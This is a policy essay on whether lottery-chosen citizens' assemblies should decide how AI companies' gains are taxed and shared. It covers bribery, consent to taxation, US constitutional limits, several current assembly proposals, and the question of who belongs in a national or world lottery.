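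Bagg lists anonymity, media blackouts and monitoring after the trial as the usual protections for jurors. An assembly could use some of these, but it meets for months instead of days, and the public will want to know who its members are. In the fourth century BC, Athens assigned jurors to courts by lottery on the morning of the trial, so nobody knew in advance whom to bribe. An assembly could copy this by having 10,000 people follow the evidence online and drawing 100 of them to vote on the final day. Somebody who wanted to control a tenth of the votes would then have to approach about 1,000 people. However, most of the voters would have missed the face-to-face discussion.

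Companies can also reward people legally. Landa and Pevnick warn that an industry could become known for giving good jobs to former members who had helped it, without making an explicit offer. Bagg thinks career officials are more vulnerable to this than citizens who serve briefly. He is probably right about an assembly that meets for six weekends. A company might plausibly want a former regulator's expertise and contacts, but a $500,000 job for a bus driver who had just voted against a levy would look like a bribe. A citizen who spent four years in a second chamber would be more like the regulator.

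A secret ballot makes it harder for an AI company to reward individual members, because it can't check how they voted. The company could still reward all of them if the levy failed. A simple precaution would be to ban members from taking jobs, fees or gifts from AI companies for some years afterwards. Members who already work in the industry would need an exemption for their existing jobs.

### May an unelected body impose a tax?

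John Locke argued in 1689 that a government may tax people only with the consent of the majority, given either directly or through representatives they have chosen. On this view, an assembly that nobody elected has no right to impose a tax, however fair.

Under Locke's rule, a tax needs the consent of the majority, not of each person who pays it. Companies, foreign shareholders and most immigrants can't vote, but governments tax them all. Supporters of an assembly could also argue that voters consent indirectly when their representatives create the assembly and keep the power to abolish it. Lafont's example of the dictator is an answer to that argument. A referendum on the levy would be a more convincing form of consent.

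American law gives Congress the power to tax. Congress can let others settle details if it gives them enough guidance. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a charge on phone companies that a federal agency sets every three months with help from a private company. Congress might similarly fix a range of 2% to 5% for an AI levy, let an assembly recommend a rate, and have the Treasury adopt it. A court would be more likely to object if the assembly had the final say over the rate, or if Congress set no range.

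Paying the money out also requires a law, but Congress doesn't have to vote on every payment. It could pass one law that releases the fund's payout each year and lets a panel split it among purposes the law lists. The legal obstacles to dividing the money are therefore smaller than those to raising it.

Property rights could matter even more, particularly for a tax in shares:

- The US Constitution requires "direct" taxes, other than income taxes, to be divided among the states by population. If a court put the Sanders tax in this category, Mississippi would have to supply about $60 billion of the $7 trillion, however few AI shares its residents owned. Supporters could argue that it is a tax on doing business as a company, which the Supreme Court has allowed since 1911. In 2024 the Court declined to decide whether Congress may tax wealth.
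- The government must pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. If a court treated the transfer of shares as a taking and not a tax, the government might owe the owners about $7 trillion, and the public would gain nothing.
- European governments have more freedom to tax, but there are limits. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Hungary for taxing part of a dismissed civil servant's severance pay at 98%.

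These rules would bind an elected parliament just as much, so they are no reason to prefer a parliament to an assembly. But an assembly could easily spend months on a plan that a court would strike down. Its members should hear from lawyers on both sides before they choose between a tax paid in shares and one paid in cash.

### Judges in their own cause

Every member of an American assembly would receive any dividend it created. A judge who stood to gain $1,000 from a case would normally have to withdraw, but courts make an exception when everyone who could decide the case has the same interest. In 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled on federal judges' pay, including that of its own members, because no federal judge was neutral. The same reasoning applies to a dividend for everybody, since members of Congress would receive it too.

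James Madison warned of a more serious problem in 1787, that a majority can use its power to make a minority pay. If one adult in 1,000 owns a large stake in an AI company, a random panel of 100 has about a 90% chance of including none of them. Reserving a seat for a founder would make little difference to the vote. The owners have to rely on witnesses to put their case and courts to enforce their rights, as small groups do when parliaments tax them.

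Members could also vote themselves benefits that others would not share. Landa and Pevnick worry about generous pay and pensions. Elected politicians have the same conflict of interest, and the political theorist Jan-Werner Müller, quoted in *Mueller on Landemore* (2021), suggests using lottery-chosen bodies for such questions, including legislators' salaries. Each body could set the other's pay. For the fund itself, the Austrian rule against grants to members and their relatives is a good model, though it would need to allow payments to everyone on the same terms.

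### The same defects in Congress and company boards

An assembly's defects are an argument against it only if the alternatives are better. If no public body acts, the boards of AI companies will decide who gets most of the gains.

| | Lottery-chosen assembly | Congress | AI company's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members | Chance, among people who volunteer | Voters | Shareholders, or a foundation or trust |
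| Who can remove them for a bad decision | Nobody | Voters, every two or six years | Whoever chose them |
| How money can influence them | Bribes, later jobs, one-sided experts | Donations, lobbying, later jobs | Their own shares and fees |
| Personal stake in a levy | The same dividend as everyone | The same dividend, and campaign money | Often shares that would lose value |

Boards are in one sense the most accountable of the three, because investors watch them closely, but investors are the wrong people to oversee how AI gains are distributed. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh a stated public benefit against shareholders' interests. In Delaware, where both are registered, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty. A laid-off call-centre worker without shares who thinks a board has ignored the public can't vote for its directors or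 sue them.

Congress is more accountable than an assembly but less independent. Voters can replace its members, and everyone knows who made the decision, but the members depend on donors. An assembly is therefore most useful where politicians have a conflict of interest, for instance if AI companies fund their campaigns, or if the government owns shares in AI companies while deciding how strictly to regulate them.

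### What follows for each degree of authority

Almost none of these objections applies to an assembly that only makes recommendations, and most of the critics welcome such bodies. *Lafont Proposes Institutionalized, Advisory Mini-publics* (2024) reproduces passages from Lafont's book in which she says that they could give minorities "a powerful tool to challenge consolidated majorities". If Congress left immigrants out of an AI dividend, for example, they could point to an assembly that had heard the arguments and wanted to include them. Landa and Pevnick warn that the public should treat the advice as evidence and not as an instruction, because people would have as much reason to bribe an assembly that everyone obeys as one with legal power.

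**Setting the agenda.** An assembly that could force Congress to vote on a levy would bind nobody outside Congress, but it would make politicians take a public position on a subject their donors might prefer them to avoid. Companies might lobby the assembly not to propose a levy, so Congress should keep its own right to propose one.

British Columbia's assembly on voting systems is the usual model for having an assembly draft a proposal that voters then decide on, but Landa and Pevnick think it worked partly because nobody could be sure in advance who would gain from a new system. The losers from an AI levy know who they are and have a great deal of money to spend on influencing both the assembly and the referendum. Lafont (2017) argues that if voters who have not followed the deliberation make the final decision, their uninformed opinions may cancel out its benefits, but if they simply trust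 the assembly, they are deferring blindly. Sending voters a short statement of the arguments on both sides, as Oregon does, reduces this problem but does not remove it. A referendum would also provide the consent that Locke thought taxation required.

The objections to giving randomly chosen citizens the final decision are strongest when an assembly decides how much to take from companies. It would be imposing a tax without an election, on a small group with almost no members in the assembly, and the companies would have trillions of dollars at stake and so a strong motive to interfere. The objections are weaker against a panel that divides a payout the public already owns, under a law that Congress can change, with new members every year. They are weakest against Bagg's juries, which would answer one narrow question. Lafont would still object to the panel, since people outside it could not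 make it share their priorities. The panel might also have less power than it appeared to. If it gave $100 billion to health care, Congress could cut its own health budget by the same amount, leaving hospitals no better off.

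## Proposals for assemblies on AI and what each would decide

Politicians and campaigners have proposed several citizens' assemblies on AI. Only the plan from One Project would explicitly have citizens decide how to share the wealth from AI. It would also require the most new institutions, including an international agency.

| | Irish national assembly | World assembly on the pace of AI | Global AI Assembly | UN citizens' track |
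|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes it | A parliamentary committee | Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang | One Project | About 30 research and campaign groups |
| Convener | Parliament and government | Independent of AI companies and governments | A new international agency | Local groups, with the UN hearing the results |
| Members | Residents chosen by lottery | People who represent humanity's diversity | Citizens chosen by lottery, from local to world level | Community groups and some formal assemblies |
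| Subject | How Ireland should deal with AI | How fast the most powerful AI should advance | Rules, goals, wealth and ownership | AI governance in general |
| Authority | Advice | A witness that rivals can trust | Binding goals and limits | Evidence that officials agree to consider |
| Enforcement | Irish law, if parliament acts | Mutual trust, backed by outside evaluators | Chip controls, regulation, taxes, shares and lawsuits | Reviews of what governments promised |
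| Status in late 2026 | Recommended twice | Proposed | Proposed | Workshops and a toolkit under way |

### The proposals in detail

Ireland's proposal is the most conventional. The Irish parliament's committee on AI first asked for an assembly on "AI policy and ethics" as one of 85 recommendations, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*. It asked again in June 2026. In Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the committee's vice-chair, James Geoghegan, cited an estimate that AI could affect up to 40% of Irish jobs. His party is in government, which should help the proposal, but a committee cannot create an assembly. Parliament set up earlier ones by passing resolutions that fixed their remits.

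The assembly's remit would need to be narrower. According to Geoghegan's press release, it would consider how the country should deal with the transformation, which is about as broad as the question that produced 20 loose proposals in Switzerland. The assembly could instead decide what the Future Ireland Fund should be for if AI profits make it grow. The state has put some of its revenue into this savings fund since 2024 because American companies pay so much tax in Ireland.

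Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, start from a different problem. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower improvement of the most powerful models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. Both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. But neither company wants to slow down alone, and neither do the American and Chinese governments. Landemore and Tang compare this to a "stag hunt", in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, while any of them can catch a hare alone. With made-up numbers, the value of each choice to one country might be:

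| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 3 |

If a country's rival slows down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p on average to that country and racing is worth 3, so it should slow down only if p is above 75%. Landemore and Tang argue that both sides need a way to check on each other and a witness they both believe. Evaluators hired by the companies can't be that witness for a rival government, so Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly. If the assembly's testimony raised p from 60% to 80%, both sides would slow down.

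This works only if the numbers are roughly right. If a country thinks that racing while its rival slows down is worth 5, then racing is better whatever the rival does, and no witness can help. Landemore and Tang think a temporary lead is worth less than a shared slowdown, because it might ruin everyone, including the leader. President Trump seems to disagree. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". The same article collects five national polls in which 55% to 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. An assembly might add to this public pressure, but it would then be trying to change the politics of the race, which is harder than reassuring countries that already want to stop.

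One Project proposes a Global AI Assembly modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Citizens' assemblies would set goals and limits for AI and decide how to share the wealth it creates, and experts would turn these decisions into standards. Existing governments would do most of the enforcing, for example by controlling exports of advanced chips.

One Project argues that this could work without China, just as the nuclear agency did not need Soviet agreement on every point. But the Soviet Union was a founding member of that agency, so the precedent shows that rivals can join the same body and offers little evidence that a body can work without one of them. One Project also calls the French climate convention's recommendations "binding", although the government rejected or weakened most of them. Because the new agency would both set safety limits and hold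 shares in AI companies, it would have the conflict of interest that Nathan Sanders and Schneier see in the senator's wealth fund.

The campaign for a citizens' track is more modest. Campaigners want the public's views to routinely reach meetings like the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first held in Geneva in July 2026 with delegations from 163 countries. They asked the UN to invite assemblies around the world to discuss its questions and report to the 2027 Dialogue, and to include the public in reviews of whether governments keep their commitments (Connected by Data's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026)). Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* summarises their white paper, which calls the official openings for these views "docking points".

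Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* describes three formats for public discussion: short community conversations, longer community assemblies and formal citizens' assemblies. Most of the discussions would use the first two formats, which are not citizens' assemblies in the strict sense. These are cheap and can reach people a lottery misses, but organisers can fill them with their own supporters.

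### What anyone has agreed to

Very little of this has official backing. Switzerland's foreign ministry was a partner in the citizens' track's first workshop, according to Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026). The campaign has a temporary secretariat and in September was designing a toolkit for community assemblies, according to the Citizens' Track on AI website. In its white paper, the campaign was still asking funders to pay for the assemblies and for the institutions that would connect them.

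CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* lists "multistakeholder engagement" among the meeting's recurring themes. That usually means hearing from companies, charities and academics, and a government can do it without consulting any randomly chosen people. Campaigners will soon have two more chances, at an AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027 and at the second UN Dialogue in New York the same year. New co-chairs were planning the New York meeting by November 2026 (Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026)).

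In May 2026, California opened an online consultation on how automation affects people's work, the closest thing to an official process on AI and incomes. In a conversation transcribed on archive.tw (2026), Tang said the results could inform "legal or economic responses to frontier labs". Any resident can take part, so participants are not selected by lottery.

### The border problem

American companies would pay for most of these schemes, but people in other countries also have a claim to the gains, so it is unclear who should be in the lottery to select assembly members.

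Political theorists call this the boundary problem. A vote can't settle it, because somebody first has to decide who may vote. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that everyone whom a decision might affect should have a say. For decisions about AI wealth, that means almost everyone alive. A rival view is that only people who must obey a law should help make it, which would leave out a novelist in Lagos whose books trained the models.

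The choice between an American and a world assembly would largely determine the outcome. If the fund paid everyone in the world equally, each member of an American assembly would receive $43 a year instead of $1,023. In a world assembly of 100 people, with seats in proportion to population, about four members would be American and the other 96 would gain from the same change.

| | American lottery | Lottery in a smaller country | World lottery |
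|---|---|---|---|
| Who is included | People in the United States | People in that country | Everyone, in principle |
| Who must pay | AI companies based or selling there | AI companies selling or booking profits there | Mostly American companies, and Americans whose cheques would shrink |
| Who can enforce it | Congress, the tax authorities and the courts | Its own government, if it can resist trade pressure | Nobody, unless governments agree |
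| Likely bias | Keep the gains at home | Tax foreign owners | Spread the gains worldwide |

Smaller countries can tax AI companies' local sales, but the sums may be small and the politics difficult. A 3% tax on $2 billion of AI sales in France would raise $60 million, less than $1 per person. In June 2025 Canada dropped its tax on digital services after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

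Agreements between governments have not held up well either. In 2021 more than 130 countries backed a 15% minimum tax on the profits of large multinationals, and in January 2026 they agreed to exempt American multinationals from two of its main rules. If a world assembly voted for a global levy, much the same governments would have to enforce it against the same opposition.

### What a world lottery has done

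Organisers have already drawn a world assembly by lottery, the Global Assembly of 2021, which discussed climate change before and during the UN's COP26 conference in Glasgow. No list of the world's residents exists, so the organisers picked 100 points on the map at random, weighted by population density. Local organisations near each point recruited a few candidates, often by approaching people in person. A second lottery then chose 100 members, roughly matched to the world's population on traits such as age, gender and education.

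The members met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks, with interpreters, and local hosts helped those who lacked a computer or a good connection. In Glasgow they presented a declaration that called for a fair division of responsibility between countries, but they did not specify how much any country should pay. No government had promised to act on the declaration, and it had no visible effect on the agreement reached there.

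Its successor, the Global Citizens' Assembly, is designed to connect local community assemblies to a global one. The citizens' track on AI is modelled on one on climate, which campaigners launched at COP30 in Brazil in 2025. Writing for Democracy Without Borders, Landemore described an earlier, larger plan to launch a permanent global assembly at a UN summit in 2024. Two years later, campaigners were still asking the UN for a place to report.

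In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore notes that Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in 2022 to discuss bullying in virtual reality. She proposes that AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do. The answers would produce a draft "global constitution" within months. People would then improve it by discussing it with one another online, and national assemblies and a final world assembly could amend or replace it.

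The plan is quick, but its first stage would leave out the roughly 2.2 billion people offline, many of whom the 2021 lottery could have reached. Landemore concedes that the draft would have limited legitimacy and that the models may distort what people tell them. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* in which some models gave more secular or individualist answers than any society. A survey about AI wealth would pose another difficulty, because the companies running it would be the ones paying.

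She does not expect a court to enforce the result. Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, it would gain force as governments and campaigners cited it. Countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or to chips. But cutting off chips would hardly punish the United States, which controls much of the supply.

A closer but discouraging precedent for a worldwide norm about money is the UN General Assembly's 1970 target for rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid. Only four countries met it in 2024. An unenforceable norm can still help somewhat, since the target gives campaigners a figure to quote, but the people who were owed the money in 1970 mostly did not get it.

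### Splitting the question between two lotteries

A national body and a world assembly could each decide the part that suits it. Congress, advised by an American assembly, could fix the share of a fund's payout that goes abroad, and a world assembly could decide who receives that share. Using the $350 billion payout from the Sanders bill, the amounts per year would be:

| Share sent abroad | Each person in America | Each person abroad, if all get the same | Each of the world's poorest 800 million, if only they are paid |
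|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,023 | $0 | $0 |
| 10% | $921 | about $4 | about $44 |
| 25% | $768 | about $11 | about $109 |

The last column covers roughly the number of people who live on less than $3 a day. If Americans gave up a tenth of their cheques and all of it went to this group, each person in it would receive about as much as if the whole fund were divided equally among everyone on Earth. An American assembly that would never vote to cut each American's cheque to $43 might well accept $921, so the assemblies drawn by the two lotteries differ more in principle than in what they might accept in practice.

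Congress would give the world assembly authority over its share, much as Marlene Engelhorn gave the 50 Austrians theirs. That solves the enforcement problem, but if AI companies owe something to the people who wrote the world's books and code, it also lets the country that holds the money decide how much of that debt to pay. The world assembly could at least publish the share it thinks fair, so that if Congress refused to provide it, the refusal would be public.

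### Values beforehand, review afterwards

Apart from the difficulty of borders, some decisions about AI need speed or expertise that random selection cannot provide. The most promising solution is to divide the tasks. Citizens would decide in advance what matters most and how much risk is acceptable. When something goes wrong, experts would work out what happened, and officials would respond within the limits citizens had set. Citizens would then judge whether the officials had kept to those limits.

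One Project proposes the first half of this process, in which assemblies set goals and leave the implementation to experts. The review at the end matters as much, because whoever turns a goal into a rule can change the goal. If a wealth fund's managers voted against a costly safety measure at an AI company and said it would not have worked, a citizens' jury like the ones Bagg proposes could decide whether that was the real reason for their vote.

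Citizens' assemblies have taken months, although One Project says that one "can produce policy in weeks". The 2021 Global Assembly met for 11 weeks after months of preparation, and Climate Assembly UK took about eight months from its first meeting to its report. AI companies release new models faster than that, so an assembly should avoid rules that go out of date. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can change that number as technology improves. An assembly would do better to set a condition, such as "no company may release a system that evaluators cannot keep inside a test environment", and let evaluators decide whether a system meets it. Members should then approve the evaluators' definition of "cannot", because otherwise they would have to take it on trust.

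One Project argues that an assembly need not see classified operations, since Congress does not approve individual military missions. But congressional committees can examine secret evidence afterwards, and citizens who review conduct from the public record alone may see only what officials want them to see. Members would also need the companies' private accounts to judge whether a levy is affordable.

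American grand juries show that ordinary people can work with secrets, but also how this can fail. They consist of 16 to 23 citizens who hear evidence in private and decide whether to charge a suspect. In 2010 federal prosecutors handled about 162,000 cases, and grand juries refused to bring charges in only 11. Prosecutors mostly bring strong cases, but they also choose the evidence, and no defence lawyer argues back. A secret review of an AI company would need an advocate on each side. If some material were too sensitive even for a secret review, a judge could check that a summary of it was fair, as American judges do when classified evidence comes up in a criminal trial.

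**Emergencies.** If AI shares fell by 40% in a month, a $7 trillion fund would shrink to $4.2 trillion, and its 5% payout would drop from $350 billion to $210 billion. If an assembly had already decided that $100 billion for retraining comes first, officials could apply the rule the same day, and the general cheque would fall from about $730 to about $320. Without a rule, officials would have to choose between laid-off workers and everyone else during the crash.

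The public might also acquire the shares in an emergency. One Project thinks this is the most likely route, because a failing AI company may need a government rescue. In September 2008 the American government took a stake of almost 80% in the insurer AIG in return for an emergency loan. It later sold its shares at a profit, which went to the Treasury and the Federal Reserve. The terms of the rescue were settled within days, which left no time to ask citizens how large the stake should be or who should benefit. An assembly could answer both questions before the next rescue, which may be its best chance to influence how much the public gets.

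### The five decisions

The same division of work can apply to the five decisions about AI gains. Assemblies suit mostly moral questions that come up rarely, not technical questions that come up every week.

| Decision | Values or estimates? | How often to revise it | Best mix | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much to take, and from whom | Both | Every few years for a yearly levy; a one-time tax is hard to undo | Experts estimate the effects, an assembly recommends, parliament decides | A tax needs elected consent, and members can't forecast how companies will react |
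| By what instrument | Mostly estimates and law | Rarely | Experts and parliament, with an assembly's advice on public ownership | Courts could strike down a badly designed tax |
| Who is eligible | Mostly values | About once a decade | An assembly drafts, then parliament or a referendum approves | No expert can say who deserves a share |
| Cash, services or saving | Mostly values, once the sum is known | Every year or two | A standing citizens' panel, under a law that parliament can change | The money is already public, and losers can win next time |
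| Who runs the fund | Estimates for daily work, values for its aims | Daily work constantly; aims every five years or so | Professional managers, with aims set by parliament on an assembly's advice and citizens' juries to review conduct | Managers need speed and expertise, but they may put returns ahead of safety |

Separate bodies could make conflicting decisions. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes parallel juries on subjects such as safety and economic change, with a "meta-jury" to resolve disagreements between them. A simpler precaution is to make the decisions in sequence, starting with eligibility, because a scheme's purpose helps determine its size.

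If the purpose is to compensate people who lose their jobs, the cost depends on how many there are. Paying two million people $20,000 each would cost $40 billion a year, and a 3% levy would raise that only if AI revenue reached about $1.3 trillion, far above today's level. If the purpose is instead to return common property, the amount depends on what share of the companies' value came from the public's work, which an assembly would have to decide. An assembly that set the levy before choosing its purpose might not raise enough money to achieve it.

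**How much to take, and from whom.** The Irish proposal and the citizens' track leave this decision with governments, and One Project would rely on governments to collect the money. The case for a binding vote by citizens is weak here because of concerns about consent and bribery, but an assembly's advice would still be valuable because politicians may depend on the companies' donations. Experts should give the assembly a range of estimates. Members could then recommend a rate and the conditions for changing it, such as raising it from 3% to 4% if investment holds up for three years. The assembly should also be free to recommend no levy at all, because its approval of one would otherwise mean little.

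The choice of instrument, such as a tax or public shareholding, is mostly a matter of accounting, company law and what a court would allow. The one question of principle is whether the public should own part of the companies its government regulates. Assembly members could reasonably spend a weekend on that, but they should leave the choice between a tax on tokens and a tax on revenue to people who can test which is easier to avoid.

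The question of who is eligible for a share of AI gains is the one best suited to an assembly. It depends on what people owe each other, and noncitizen immigrants can sit in an assembly, although they can't vote in a referendum or for Congress.

One Project and Landemore both want referendums to follow assemblies, and in the Irish experiment on basic income, people on the losing side rated this combination highest. But the United States has never held a national referendum, and its constitution doesn't provide for one. Congress would have to approve the rules itself, or individual states could hold votes on their own funds. In countries that do hold referendums, voters should see the assembly's reasons alongside its draft, particularly if the draft would pay people who can't vote.

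One Project would let the public divide an AI dividend through participatory budgeting. Evidence from Spain supports the idea, since councils there carry out such decisions more often than others. But One Project's main example, Porto Alegre in Brazil, allocated at most $160 million in a year, less than a two-thousandth of $350 billion. Participatory budgets are also usually open to anyone, so a panel chosen by lottery would be harder for organised groups to dominate. It could start with a tenth of the payout, and parliament could increase the share if the panel's choices proved sound.

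An AI fund could be run like Norway's Oil Fund, which the central bank manages day to day under rules from the finance ministry and parliament. Citizens chosen by lottery would be poor at picking investments and easy targets for anyone with shares to sell, but they could do two other jobs. Every five years or so, an assembly could advise on how much return the fund should give up for safety, workers or people abroad. It should have to name a figure, which the Norwegian assembly did not do. Between those reviews, juries could investigate particular decisions, such as a vote against a safety measure. Their verdicts should have consequences for the managers, such as a public hearing on whether they keep their jobs.
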